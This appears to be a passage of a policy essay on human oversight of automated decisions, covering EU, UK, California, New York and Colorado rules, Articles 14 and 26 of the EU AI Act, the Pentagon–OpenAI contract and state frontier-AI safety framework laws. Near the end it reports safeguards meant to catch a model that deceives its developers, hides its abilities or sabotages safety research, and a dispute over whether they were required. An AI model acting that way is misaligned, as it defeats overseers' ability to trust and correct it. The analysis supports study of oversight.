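The Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Giving an officer a reject button would take a decision outside this definition, even if the officer never pressed it or read a file. The test works like a capability duty, whereas the ICO's reading of "meaningful" depends on what the reviewer does.

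### California defines human involvement

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) covered technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it, which could include software that only advises a person. The final regulations are much narrower. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

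The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* says the change focuses the rules on a higher-risk use of the technology and makes them simpler for businesses to implement. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that businesses had complained that the earlier definition could cover spreadsheets and calculators, and that Governor Newsom had urged caution.

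The regulations define what the human must do, so a business can't avoid the narrower trigger just by involving a person. According to the National Law Review, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must "review and analyze" it together with any other relevant information, and must have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If nobody does this for a significant decision, such as whether to hire someone, the business must assess the risks, notify people in advance, and give them the right to information and, with some exceptions, the right to opt out. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions.

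The recruiter in the example probably meets two of these requirements. Training can teach someone what the scores mean, and the employer can give that person authority to override them. Both are easy to document. If the 300 rejections fail, it is because nobody can do much analysis in 16 seconds.

Some commenters asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to require explicitly that reviewers have "sufficient authority, resources, and time". The agency refused, but its *FSOR Appendix B* explains that the duty to analyse the output already includes "devoting the necessary time and resources" to it. This explanation would help an applicant or an investigator argue against the 16-second approval. However, a recruiter who reads only the regulation would not see it, because it appears in the agency's reply to comments.

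Businesses also proposed testing whether the reviewer was equipped to analyse outputs "when appropriate", without requiring review of each result. That would have tested the reviewer's ability rather than what they did, so a well-trained recruiter who never opened a rejected application could have passed. The agency kept its wording but noted that a reviewer does not have to analyse "all" information. An employer will therefore have some room to argue that only the score and a short summary were relevant.

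Other commenters warned that even glancing human involvement would let companies escape the law, and that businesses had already used this strategy in New York. The agency replied that a business cannot "self-certify out of coverage" and called its definition a "performance-based standard". The first claim is legally correct, because a false claim of human involvement would not remove the duty, but in practice a business makes the initial judgment about its own reviewers. The second is generous, because the definition specifies what reviewers must do but doesn't require them to catch any particular share of the software's mistakes.

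The recruiter's day comes out differently under each test:

| Test | The 100 applications read for four minutes | The 300 approved in 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| EU: "solely" automated, as read in the Uber case | Probably outside the restriction | Probably covered, if a court finds the review symbolic |
| UK: no "meaningful human involvement" | Probably outside, if the recruiter meets the ICO's criteria | Covered, on the ICO's draft view |
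| UK intelligence services: no opportunity to intervene | Outside | Outside |
| California: no reviewer who understands, analyses and can change the result | Probably outside | Probably covered, because there is little analysis |

The intelligence services would not normally be judging these applications, but their test shows how much difference the word "opportunity" makes.

### New York's missing audits

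New York City's Local Law 144 applies on a different basis, which is how much weight an employer gives its software. The law requires a yearly independent bias audit of each covered hiring tool, a published summary of the results and notice to applicants. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Read naturally, "substantially assist" could include most software that ranks job applicants.

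The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed this phrase. DCWP's *Proposed Rule Amendments* defined it to cover an employer that relies "solely" on a score, ranking or similar output, with no other factors considered. It also covers an employer that gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a human's decision. The final rule took effect in July 2023.

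An employer can stay outside this definition even when its software largely determines who gets the job. Suppose the software's score counts for 30 per cent of an applicant's total, and a recruiter's ratings for experience and education count for 35 per cent each, all on a scale from 1 to 10. The recruiter is in a hurry and gives every applicant a 6 or a 7 for both, while the software's scores range from 1 to 10.

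- Largest difference the software can make: 9 × 0.30 = 2.7 points
- Largest difference the recruiter makes: (1 × 0.35) + (1 × 0.35) = 0.7 points

The software therefore has almost four times as much effect on the ranking, although the employer can truthfully say it gave the score less weight than either of the other criteria. Under the approach in SCHUFA, a court would ask how often low scores led to rejection, and that rate is much harder to disguise with a table of weights.

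Few employers have published audits. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found audit results from only five companies about two months after the law took effect. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators later checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the software.

The missing reports don't prove that the other 373 employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used hiring software at all. Others may have used it in a way that fell outside the rule, or decided that they had, and the law did not require them to publish that decision. An outsider finds no report in any of these cases, so a missing report shows neither compliance nor a violation. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

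The same discretion may affect which audits employers publish. Nearly all published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The tools may have been reasonably fair, but an employer that received a bad result could also have reduced the software's official weight, declared itself outside the law and published nothing.

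The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In the audit, published in December 2025, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised DCWP's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its employer reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one instance of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

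These potential violations suggest that a more careful regulator could have found much more to investigate, though they do not show that more than half of the companies broke the law. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Those are the employers that a regulator most needs to find. The city has agreed to most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

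Better enforcement would catch covered employers that ignored the law. It would not stop the employer with the 30 per cent weighting, which could explain its whole process to a judge and quite possibly win. To stop that employer, the city would have to change the rule. A smaller improvement would be to make every employer that uses scoring software record why it considers itself outside the law and give the record to DCWP, much as Pentagon officials must document exemptions from senior review. Some employers would write poor explanations, but an inspector would at least know whom to question.

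### Colorado looks at the software's influence

Colorado has gone further in separating what triggers its law from whether a human reviews the decision. Its governor signed a law on 14 May 2026 that replaces the state's 2024 AI law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions*. From 1 January 2027, duties such as explaining unfavourable decisions will apply when a covered tool "materially influences" a decision. Software can influence a decision even if a human has the final say, so adding a reviewer does not automatically remove the duties.

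"Materially influences" needs a definition. The state's attorney general proposed rules in August 2026 and scheduled a hearing for 26 October, according to Ogletree Deakins (2026). Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* describes a presumption of influence based partly on the software's output being consistent with the final outcome. If a recruiter looks at a ranked list and hires from the top, the proposed rules would presume that the list influenced the choice. All 400 of the recruiter's decisions in the example would probably be covered, including those that took four minutes.

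This will include some employers whose staff review applications properly, since a careful recruiter will often agree with accurate software. But the presumption is easier to justify than a finding that the review was worthless, because the employer has the records and can rebut it by showing that the software made little difference. The employer might still occasionally hire the second person on the list to weaken the pattern.

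The proposal would also exclude tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review from its definition of automated decision-making technology. This exemption makes sense for software that turns a PDF into plain text, but less so for a language model that reduces a ten-page application to three sentences and leaves out the applicant's most relevant job. A recruiter could read that summary carefully and reject the applicant for lack of experience without ever learning that the software had omitted the job.

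## Does the EU AI Act require oversight that works?

A high-risk AI system remains subject to the EU AI Act's high-risk rules even if a person reviews its decisions, although such review can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, human involvement can't change that purpose and so doesn't affect the classification, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The Act requires every high-risk system to allow human oversight.

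Article 14 of the Act requires providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to put suitable people in charge of overseeing it. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that those people must catch.

### What the provider must build

Under Article 14(1), in the European Commission's consolidated text, a high-risk system must be designed so that it "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. "Can be" makes this a capability duty, and "effectively" describes how good the capability must be. Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable the overseers to do:

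- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

All five are also capability duties. Suppose the vendor of the lender's system supplies a 60-page manual, a banner warning analysts not to trust the score blindly, a chart of the factors behind each score, an override button and a stop button. The vendor can point to something for every item on the list, yet the analysts may still miss most wrongful refusals.

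The item on automation bias is the easiest to satisfy on paper because it only requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the bias. Awareness may not change what they do. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a warning did not stop professionals from following a discriminatory model.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies the whole list, which is sensible in some cases. Software that ranks applications once a night hardly needs a stop button, though a recruiter does need a way to reverse a rejection. But a provider could also decide that explaining individual scores would be disproportionately expensive. Paragraph 3 makes that argument harder, because it requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It does not mention the provider's costs, although a court might still consider them as part of proportionality.

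The phrase also appears only in paragraph 4. A provider that leaves out one of the five abilities must still meet paragraph 1, so it would need to explain how people can oversee the system effectively without that ability.

Paragraph 3 also lets the provider choose whether to build an oversight measure into the system "when technically feasible", identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The lender's vendor could program the system to hold every refusal until a loan officer has opened the applicant's file, or it could add a sentence to the instructions telling the lender to check refusals. Adding the sentence costs much less, and its value depends on what Article 26 requires the lender to do.

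### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This rules out some token appointments. An analyst who isn't allowed to reverse a refusal lacks authority, whatever their job title. The lender's two analysts, who have about 14 seconds for each of the day's 4,000 applications, arguably lack support. But the article doesn't define "support", and the lender could argue that it means a manual and a help desk.

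Assigning a capable person makes oversight possible but does not ensure it happens. The deployer must also monitor the system based on the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The monitoring duty requires the deployer to do something, though watching a dashboard may be enough. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance fulfil this duty by complying with those rules, so a bank's existing committees and reports might suffice.

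| Provision | Duty-holder | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) and 14(4): people can oversee the system | Provider | Capability |
| 14(5): no action on a biometric match until two people confirm it | Provider, partly through steps the deployer carries out | Conduct |
| 26(2): assign competent people with authority and support | Deployer | Capability |
| 26(5): monitor the system and suspend it if necessary | Deployer | Conduct |
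| 26(6): keep the system's logs for at least six months | Deployer | Proof |

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies a gap between the two articles. Providers must specify oversight measures, but on the paper's reading deployers do not have to implement them. The deployer's general duty to follow instructions "does not clearly extend to establishing complex oversight mechanisms", and its monitoring duty is passive. A vendor could therefore design a good review process, the lender could ignore it, and both could say they had complied.

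This reading is probably too generous to deployers. Article 26(1) requires them to take appropriate measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions. Article 26(3) then preserves their freedom to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That wording makes little sense if they can leave the measures out. Still, deployers can argue for the generous reading until a court rejects it.

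The stricter reading also helps only if the instructions are specific. An authority can enforce "A loan officer must read the file before the lender sends a refusal" but not "Users should exercise appropriate oversight." The vendor has a commercial reason to choose the vague version. If the system refuses 1,000 applications a day and the instructions require four minutes for each, the lender needs about 67 hours of work a day, or more than eight full-time officers. A rival product whose instructions require less would cost the lender less to use.

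### Two people for each match

The Act's most rule-like oversight duty is the two-person check on remote biometric identification in Article 14(5). Two competent people must have "separately verified and confirmed" a match before the deployer acts on it. Because the duty specifies how many people must check the match, what they must do and when, an inspector can identify a failure without deciding how much oversight is appropriate. For example, a company fails to meet the duty if it bans someone from its premises after only one guard has looked at the match.

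The word "separately" matters because two reviewers catch more errors when they judge independently. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4 per cent of them (0.2 × 0.2). If the second reviewer can see the first one's answer and always agrees, both will confirm the full 20 per cent, so the second check will catch nothing. The real figure would probably fall between the two, because some strangers look so alike that almost everyone would mistake them for the same person.

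Unusually, the provider's oversight measures must "ensure" that the deployer takes no action without the two confirmations. Software that hides a match until two people have entered their answers on separate screens would come close to doing that. It is hard to see how an instruction in a manual could ensure this.

The exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum removes much of the rule's practical effect, since these are the fields where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. The exception depends on a law, so a police force cannot exempt itself, but a national parliament can exempt every force in the country if it decides that a second reviewer is too burdensome.

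Some safeguards remain for police who search recorded footage. Under Article 26(10), they generally need authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. They must also document each use in the police file and report annually, and they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based "solely" on the system's output. Where national law has removed the two-person check, the question remains how much one officer has to do before a decision is no longer based solely on that output.

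### Who decides what "effectively" means

The Act relies on harmonised technical standards to turn its general requirements into engineering practice. A system that conforms to a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one technical standard for high-risk AI had been cited. The Commission announced the citation of that standard, EN 18286:2026, on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. It covers quality management, the procedures by which a provider runs its business, so it doesn't settle whether anyone can oversee a particular system.

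The technical standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, published it in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the public could comment until 7 October. Its headings cover several problems that the Act leaves open, including how quickly a person has to react, what happens when overseers are overloaded, and what to do when nobody could intervene in real time. For biometric systems, it has clauses on keeping the two reviewers independent and on technically preventing the release of unreviewed matches.

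The most promising heading in the draft oversight standard is "Testing for automation bias". If the final text required providers to measure how often reviewers accept wrong outputs, and set a limit on that rate, Article 14 would be much harder to satisfy with a banner. But the clause is less than a page long, and the technical standard on accuracy is not an encouraging precedent. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, it offers metrics and methods but doesn't specify how accurate a system must be before it can be sold. DIN's summary also says the oversight draft is intended mainly for organisations that put systems on the market or into service, so it may do little about a deployer that hires too few reviewers.

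Who writes these documents also matters. The members of the responsible European committee come largely from industry, and civil society groups often lack the money to take part. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in the process, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

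Commission guidelines could fill some of the gaps. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which were open for comment until 23 June, explain which systems are high-risk but not how to oversee them. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported in May that further guidelines would cover the obligations themselves. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's note *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the classification draft is not binding but is the best available guide to how authorities will act. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has its own guideline on Article 14.

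In the meantime, the provider classifies its own system, works out which duties apply, and usually assesses whether it has met them. The Act requires an outside assessor only in limited circumstances, and no regulator has to approve the system before it goes on sale. Even honest providers may struggle to classify their systems. In a 2023 study by the AppliedAI Initiative, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 AI uses, though the Act was not yet final.

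A self-assessment can easily become a form to fill in. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into guiding questions for recruitment software, such as who is responsible for oversight, at which stages it takes place, and whether the overseers have adequate training. These questions are useful to a company that wants to find problems, but one that doesn't could answer most of them by naming a recruiter, drawing a flowchart and attaching the training slides. Another question is whether the provider built mandatory human steps into the system before selling it. This is harder to answer with documents alone, because an inspector can check by trying to reject an applicant without completing a required step.

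### The timetable

No authority can yet enforce Article 14 or Article 26. The duties on high-risk systems were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, partly because technical standards were missing. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators separated the law from a larger package so that it could take effect before 2 August. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

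| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education, migration and biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems embedded in products covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

Older systems may be exempt for longer, because the Act's high-risk duties generally apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarified which systems qualify for this grace period. A lender that buys scoring software in November 2027 might therefore use it for years without having to meet either article. Frequent updates could end the exemption, but the lender and its vendor would have a reason to describe each one as minor.

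### Does "effectively" require results?

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that "effectively overseen" in Article 14 requires more than a human in the loop. In its account, an overseer supervises a process that could run without them, and can correct it. Someone who approves every output is instead a step in the process. A system could therefore have a human in the loop but no oversight. A person who watches from outside and can actually notice problems might protect people better than someone who routinely approves outputs.

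The wording of Article 14 supports this view. Overseers must be able to "properly understand" the system, "duly monitor" it and "correctly interpret" its output, and oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks. A reviewer who can't tell a good refusal from a bad one is not correctly interpreting the system's output. The Court of Justice also has a record of reading such provisions according to their purpose, as it did with Article 22 of the GDPR in SCHUFA.

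Some doubt that these words will change much. The legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto warn in Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) that oversight may become "an empty shell". They think the Act presumes that humans have almost superhuman abilities to monitor, detect, interpret and intervene, even in systems they don't fully understand. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias.

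Much of Article 14's wording also supports the sceptics. It requires that the system "can be" overseen, that people "are enabled" to act, and that they "remain aware" of a bias they may still follow. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), which models how large a penalty courts would enforce for failed oversight, notes that the article requires only that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present.

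AI agents are the hardest case for both readings. *Regulating AI Agents* calls it naive to assume that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse what it does. Stopping an agent that has already sent a payment or published a confidential file won't undo the damage. Many providers also build on another company's model and may not receive enough information about it to explain its behaviour.

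*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that the word "effectively" could still require providers to design for oversight in advance if reacting to an agent's mistakes is not effective enough. For example, a provider could have the agent submit its plan to a person before acting, and block payments above a certain size until that person agrees. On this view, a useless stop button would not meet the requirement, even though the Act mentions a stop button.

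The demanding reading seems right about providers. "Effectively" would add nothing to Article 14(1) if any button and manual were enough, and paragraph 4 describes abilities that people either have or lack when they use the product. A duty to enable these abilities can be tested by having ordinary users try the product. The reading places much less of a burden on deployers. If a system is easy to oversee but the lender's analysts don't look, the vendor has probably met Article 14, and the case against the lender depends on the weaker wording of Article 26.

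### What a regulator would have to prove

It is easy to prove that a system lacks a stop button, but when a system has all the expected features, showing that people still can't oversee it effectively requires evidence of how those people perform.

The national market surveillance authorities, which already police product safety and will enforce most of the high-risk duties, have strong powers to obtain it. They can demand documents and datasets, inspect premises without notice, take product samples and, under certain conditions, examine source code. The EU's AI Office takes over some of this work when one company makes both the system and the general-purpose model inside it.

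Suppose an authority plants 40 wrongful refusals among ordinary cases, and the lender's analysts catch 12 of them at their normal pace. The Act doesn't specify whether catching 30 per cent counts as effective oversight. The score also doesn't show whether the lender's staffing or the vendor's screen is at fault, so the two companies will blame each other.

The authority could repeat the test with fresh cases and as much time as the analysts wanted. If they then caught 34 of 40, the system would look reasonably easy to oversee, and the problem would be the 14 seconds. That would help the authority argue under Article 26(2) that the lender had not given its analysts the necessary support. If the analysts still caught only 13, either they lacked competence or the vendor's design was at fault. Testing well-trained analysts from another lender would help to show which. The authority's case against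 the vendor would be stronger if a modest change to the screen, such as displaying the applicant's income beside the score, raised the number caught to 30.

The burden of proof would partly favour the authority. Article 16 of the Act requires a provider to demonstrate that its system meets the high-risk requirements when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and a provider that had never tested its product on real users would struggle to do this. Once the EU cites a technical standard on oversight, a provider that followed it could rely on the presumption of conformity. The authority would then have to show why a product that met the standard still failed the law, which is one reason the missing number in the clause on automation bias would matter so much.

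Logs would be of limited help. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can satisfy the letter of a logging duty and still fail to show that effective oversight was possible. The lender's log might contain 4,000 approvals with the time of each, which would reveal the 14 seconds but not what the analyst could see or whether the refusal was wrong. The general minimum for keeping logs is also only six months, so an applicant who was refused in January and complained in September might find that the lender had lawfully deleted the record.

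That applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority and, in many cases, can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision. But the Act gives individuals no right to sue for a breach of its duties, so a claim for compensation has to rely on another law. One possibility is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* explains that the directive includes disclosure duties and lets courts presume that a product was defective where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive might help a patient who was injured because no doctor could interpret a diagnostic system's warnings, but it would not help the refused borrower, because it covers only injury, damaged property and lost data.

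## What happens when the bound party writes the policy that defines its duty?

A provider can argue about what "effectively overseen" means in the EU AI Act, but it can't rewrite Article 14. Some other oversight clauses come close to letting the party they bind rewrite its own duty, because they tie the duty to a policy that party writes. The Pentagon's 2026 contract with OpenAI limits the use of AI in weapons partly by reference to the Pentagon's own policy. Several American states require AI developers to follow safety frameworks that the developers write themselves. The Pentagon and the developers can therefore comply by changing their policies instead of what they do.

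### A ban that depends on Pentagon policy

In late February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply AI models for classified work at the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", which prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions.

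The red line on weapons has no exceptions, but the contract language is narrower. It forbids the Pentagon to let the system "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban therefore applies only where the Pentagon already has to keep a weapon under human control.

Critics therefore think the sentence adds little to the contract's opening permission to use the system "for all lawful purposes". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) quotes several of them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, pointed out that beyond obeying the law, the department only had to follow its own policy, which it can change whenever it wants. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, called much of the remaining language "window dressing", and Brad Carson, a former General Counsel of the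 Army, agreed.

The sentence does add a remedy, because OpenAI could terminate the contract if the department broke its own policy, whereas an outsider would struggle to do anything about a breach of an internal directive. But OpenAI would have to find out about the breach and be willing to lose the customer.

The word "control" is also a problem because Directive 3000.09 requires room for human judgment, not manual control. The department could argue that it never "requires human control", so the ban never applies. A court might reject that argument because accepting it would leave the sentence with almost no effect, but a better clause would not have made the argument possible.

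### Did the contract freeze the rules?

OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must keep meeting those standards even if it later relaxes them. When someone asked whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or the law when the Pentagon acts, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the company had intended the law at signing.

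Suppose department policy at signing required a person to approve each attack by a certain kind of drone, and a later version dropped the requirement. Under OpenAI's reading, the Pentagon still could not let the company's model direct those drones alone, but under the critics' reading it could. The question became more pressing in June, when the White House ordered the directive updated.

Howard and Versweyveld conclude that the published language does not lock in any existing rules. Its only date, 25 January 2023, is that of Directive 3000.09 and appears in a sentence about testing AI before deployment. Howard and Versweyveld read that sentence as a description of existing policy. OpenAI could respond that "must undergo" imposes a duty and that a date would serve no purpose in a mere description. Even if that is right, the date applies only to the testing requirement, because the sentence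 on human control has no date.

They also rely on Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), federal regulators had promised favourable accounting treatment to savings institutions that took over failing ones, and Congress later abolished that treatment. The institutions had agreed to comply with "all applicable statutes", which the Court understood to include later ones. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a couple lost the lifetime rail passes they had received as compensation for injuries because Congress later banned free passes.

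These cases support reading an undated reference to "applicable law" as the law in force when someone acts. They give weaker support to the idea that OpenAI could not have secured a fixed restriction. The railroad would have broken the new law by honouring the passes, but the Pentagon would not normally break any law by keeping a person in control after its policy stopped requiring one. In *Winstar*, Congress was free to change the rules, but the government still had to pay damages for breaking its promise.

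A "freezing clause", which keeps later changes in the law from affecting a contract, is rare in government procurement, and Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a court would enforce one against the US government. OpenAI could have avoided the need for one by writing the restriction into the contract itself: "The Department must not use the system to direct a weapon unless a person has approved the target, whether or not law or policy requires approval."

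OpenAI and the Pentagon came closer to this on surveillance. On 2 March they added a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The added text begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", but it also records the department's understanding that the limit covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. Because the text identifies the forbidden conduct, changing a directive would not obviously permit it. OpenAI announced no similar addition on weapons. It has published only part of the contract, so another provision could support its reading.

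### Limits that don't depend on the wording

OpenAI also argued that the Pentagon could not in practice use its models for fully autonomous weapons. It provides them only through the cloud and does not install them on "edge" devices, such as a computer inside a drone. It keeps "full discretion" over the safeguards it runs, which include classifiers that check how people use the models. Security-cleared OpenAI staff also work with the government.

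These measures may constrain the Pentagon more than the contract's sentence on weapons, because OpenAI can block a request without waiting for a court to decide what "human control" means. But a cloud model could, at least in principle, send instructions to a drone over a radio link. It could also produce a list of targets for another system to attack. OpenAI describes its staff as "in the loop", but the published terms don't require them to approve individual uses.

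"Full discretion" also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards. The Pentagon can't relax them alone, which is useful, but as an important customer it can ask OpenAI to do so. The contract therefore leaves the Pentagon to write the policy and OpenAI to write the safeguards, and the public has no say in either.

### What three state laws leave to developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. These include an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The framework must address, among other topics, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and decides on safeguards, but the developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards themselves. The law also prohibits the developer from making misleading statements about its compliance.

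New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has much the same structure. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar but adds an outside check. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

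A state can punish a developer for breaking its commitments, but the developer largely decides what they are. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety commitments, described SB 53's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

There is a reasonable case for this approach. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article presenting the Midas Project's research, Gallagher acknowledges that developers know their systems best and that conventional regulation couldn't keep pace. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. The laws at least add a penalty for breaking promises that were previously voluntary.

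SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, and at that rate the company would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. Repeated violations would cost more, and bad publicity might matter more than the fine.

### Choosing which document is binding

A developer can also publish more than one framework and decide which one the law applies to. OpenAI's best-known safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, dates from 2023 and was revised in April 2025. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as the company's framework under SB 53. The company still uses the older document for its own approach, including practices that OpenAI (2026) said "go beyond current legal requirements".

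OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains many open terms. OpenAI implements "appropriate" mitigations, tailors them "as appropriate", and reduces risks to "acceptable levels". If the remaining risk is higher, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added mitigations that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also has to document why it considers a risk acceptable and when that justification might stop holding. An investigator could test this justification, although OpenAI decides what counts as acceptable.

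Anthropic took a similar step earlier. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. According to Gallagher, the legal document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding mitigations to them. An honest company might separate the two so that it can try ambitious safety practices without risking a fine each time one fails. But breaking the most demanding promises may then have no legal consequence.

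Laws like SB 53 create the incentive to be vague that worried Justice Scalia in *Norton*. They make a precise framework riskier to publish than a vague one and set only a low minimum for what a framework must contain.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's policy for such models included safeguards against misalignment during large-scale internal use. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research.

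The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

OpenAI gave its explanation in a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every internal deployment of a High cybersecurity model required the safeguards. It had meant to require them only when a model had that capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

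The clarification added a condition to the trigger, and OpenAI could not reliably test for it. The company acknowledges in the system card that it lacked "robust evaluations" of long-range autonomy and had to use substitutes. A spokesperson said that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

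OpenAI's interpretation makes some engineering sense, because a model that is good at hacking but can't work alone for long is less likely to carry out a complicated plan against its developer. The company also disclosed the problem itself. But a sensible reason for the condition doesn't show that the framework contained it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that commentators Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion.

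The answer mattered because OpenAI might have failed the stricter test. It had monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it concedes in the system card that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment.

California's Attorney General could have asked a court to decide what the framework meant, but the office would not say whether it was investigating. Judges often interpret ambiguous contract terms against the party that wrote them. SB 53 has no equivalent rule for frameworks, so in practice OpenAI interpreted its own wording and released the model.

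### Had a model reached "Critical"?

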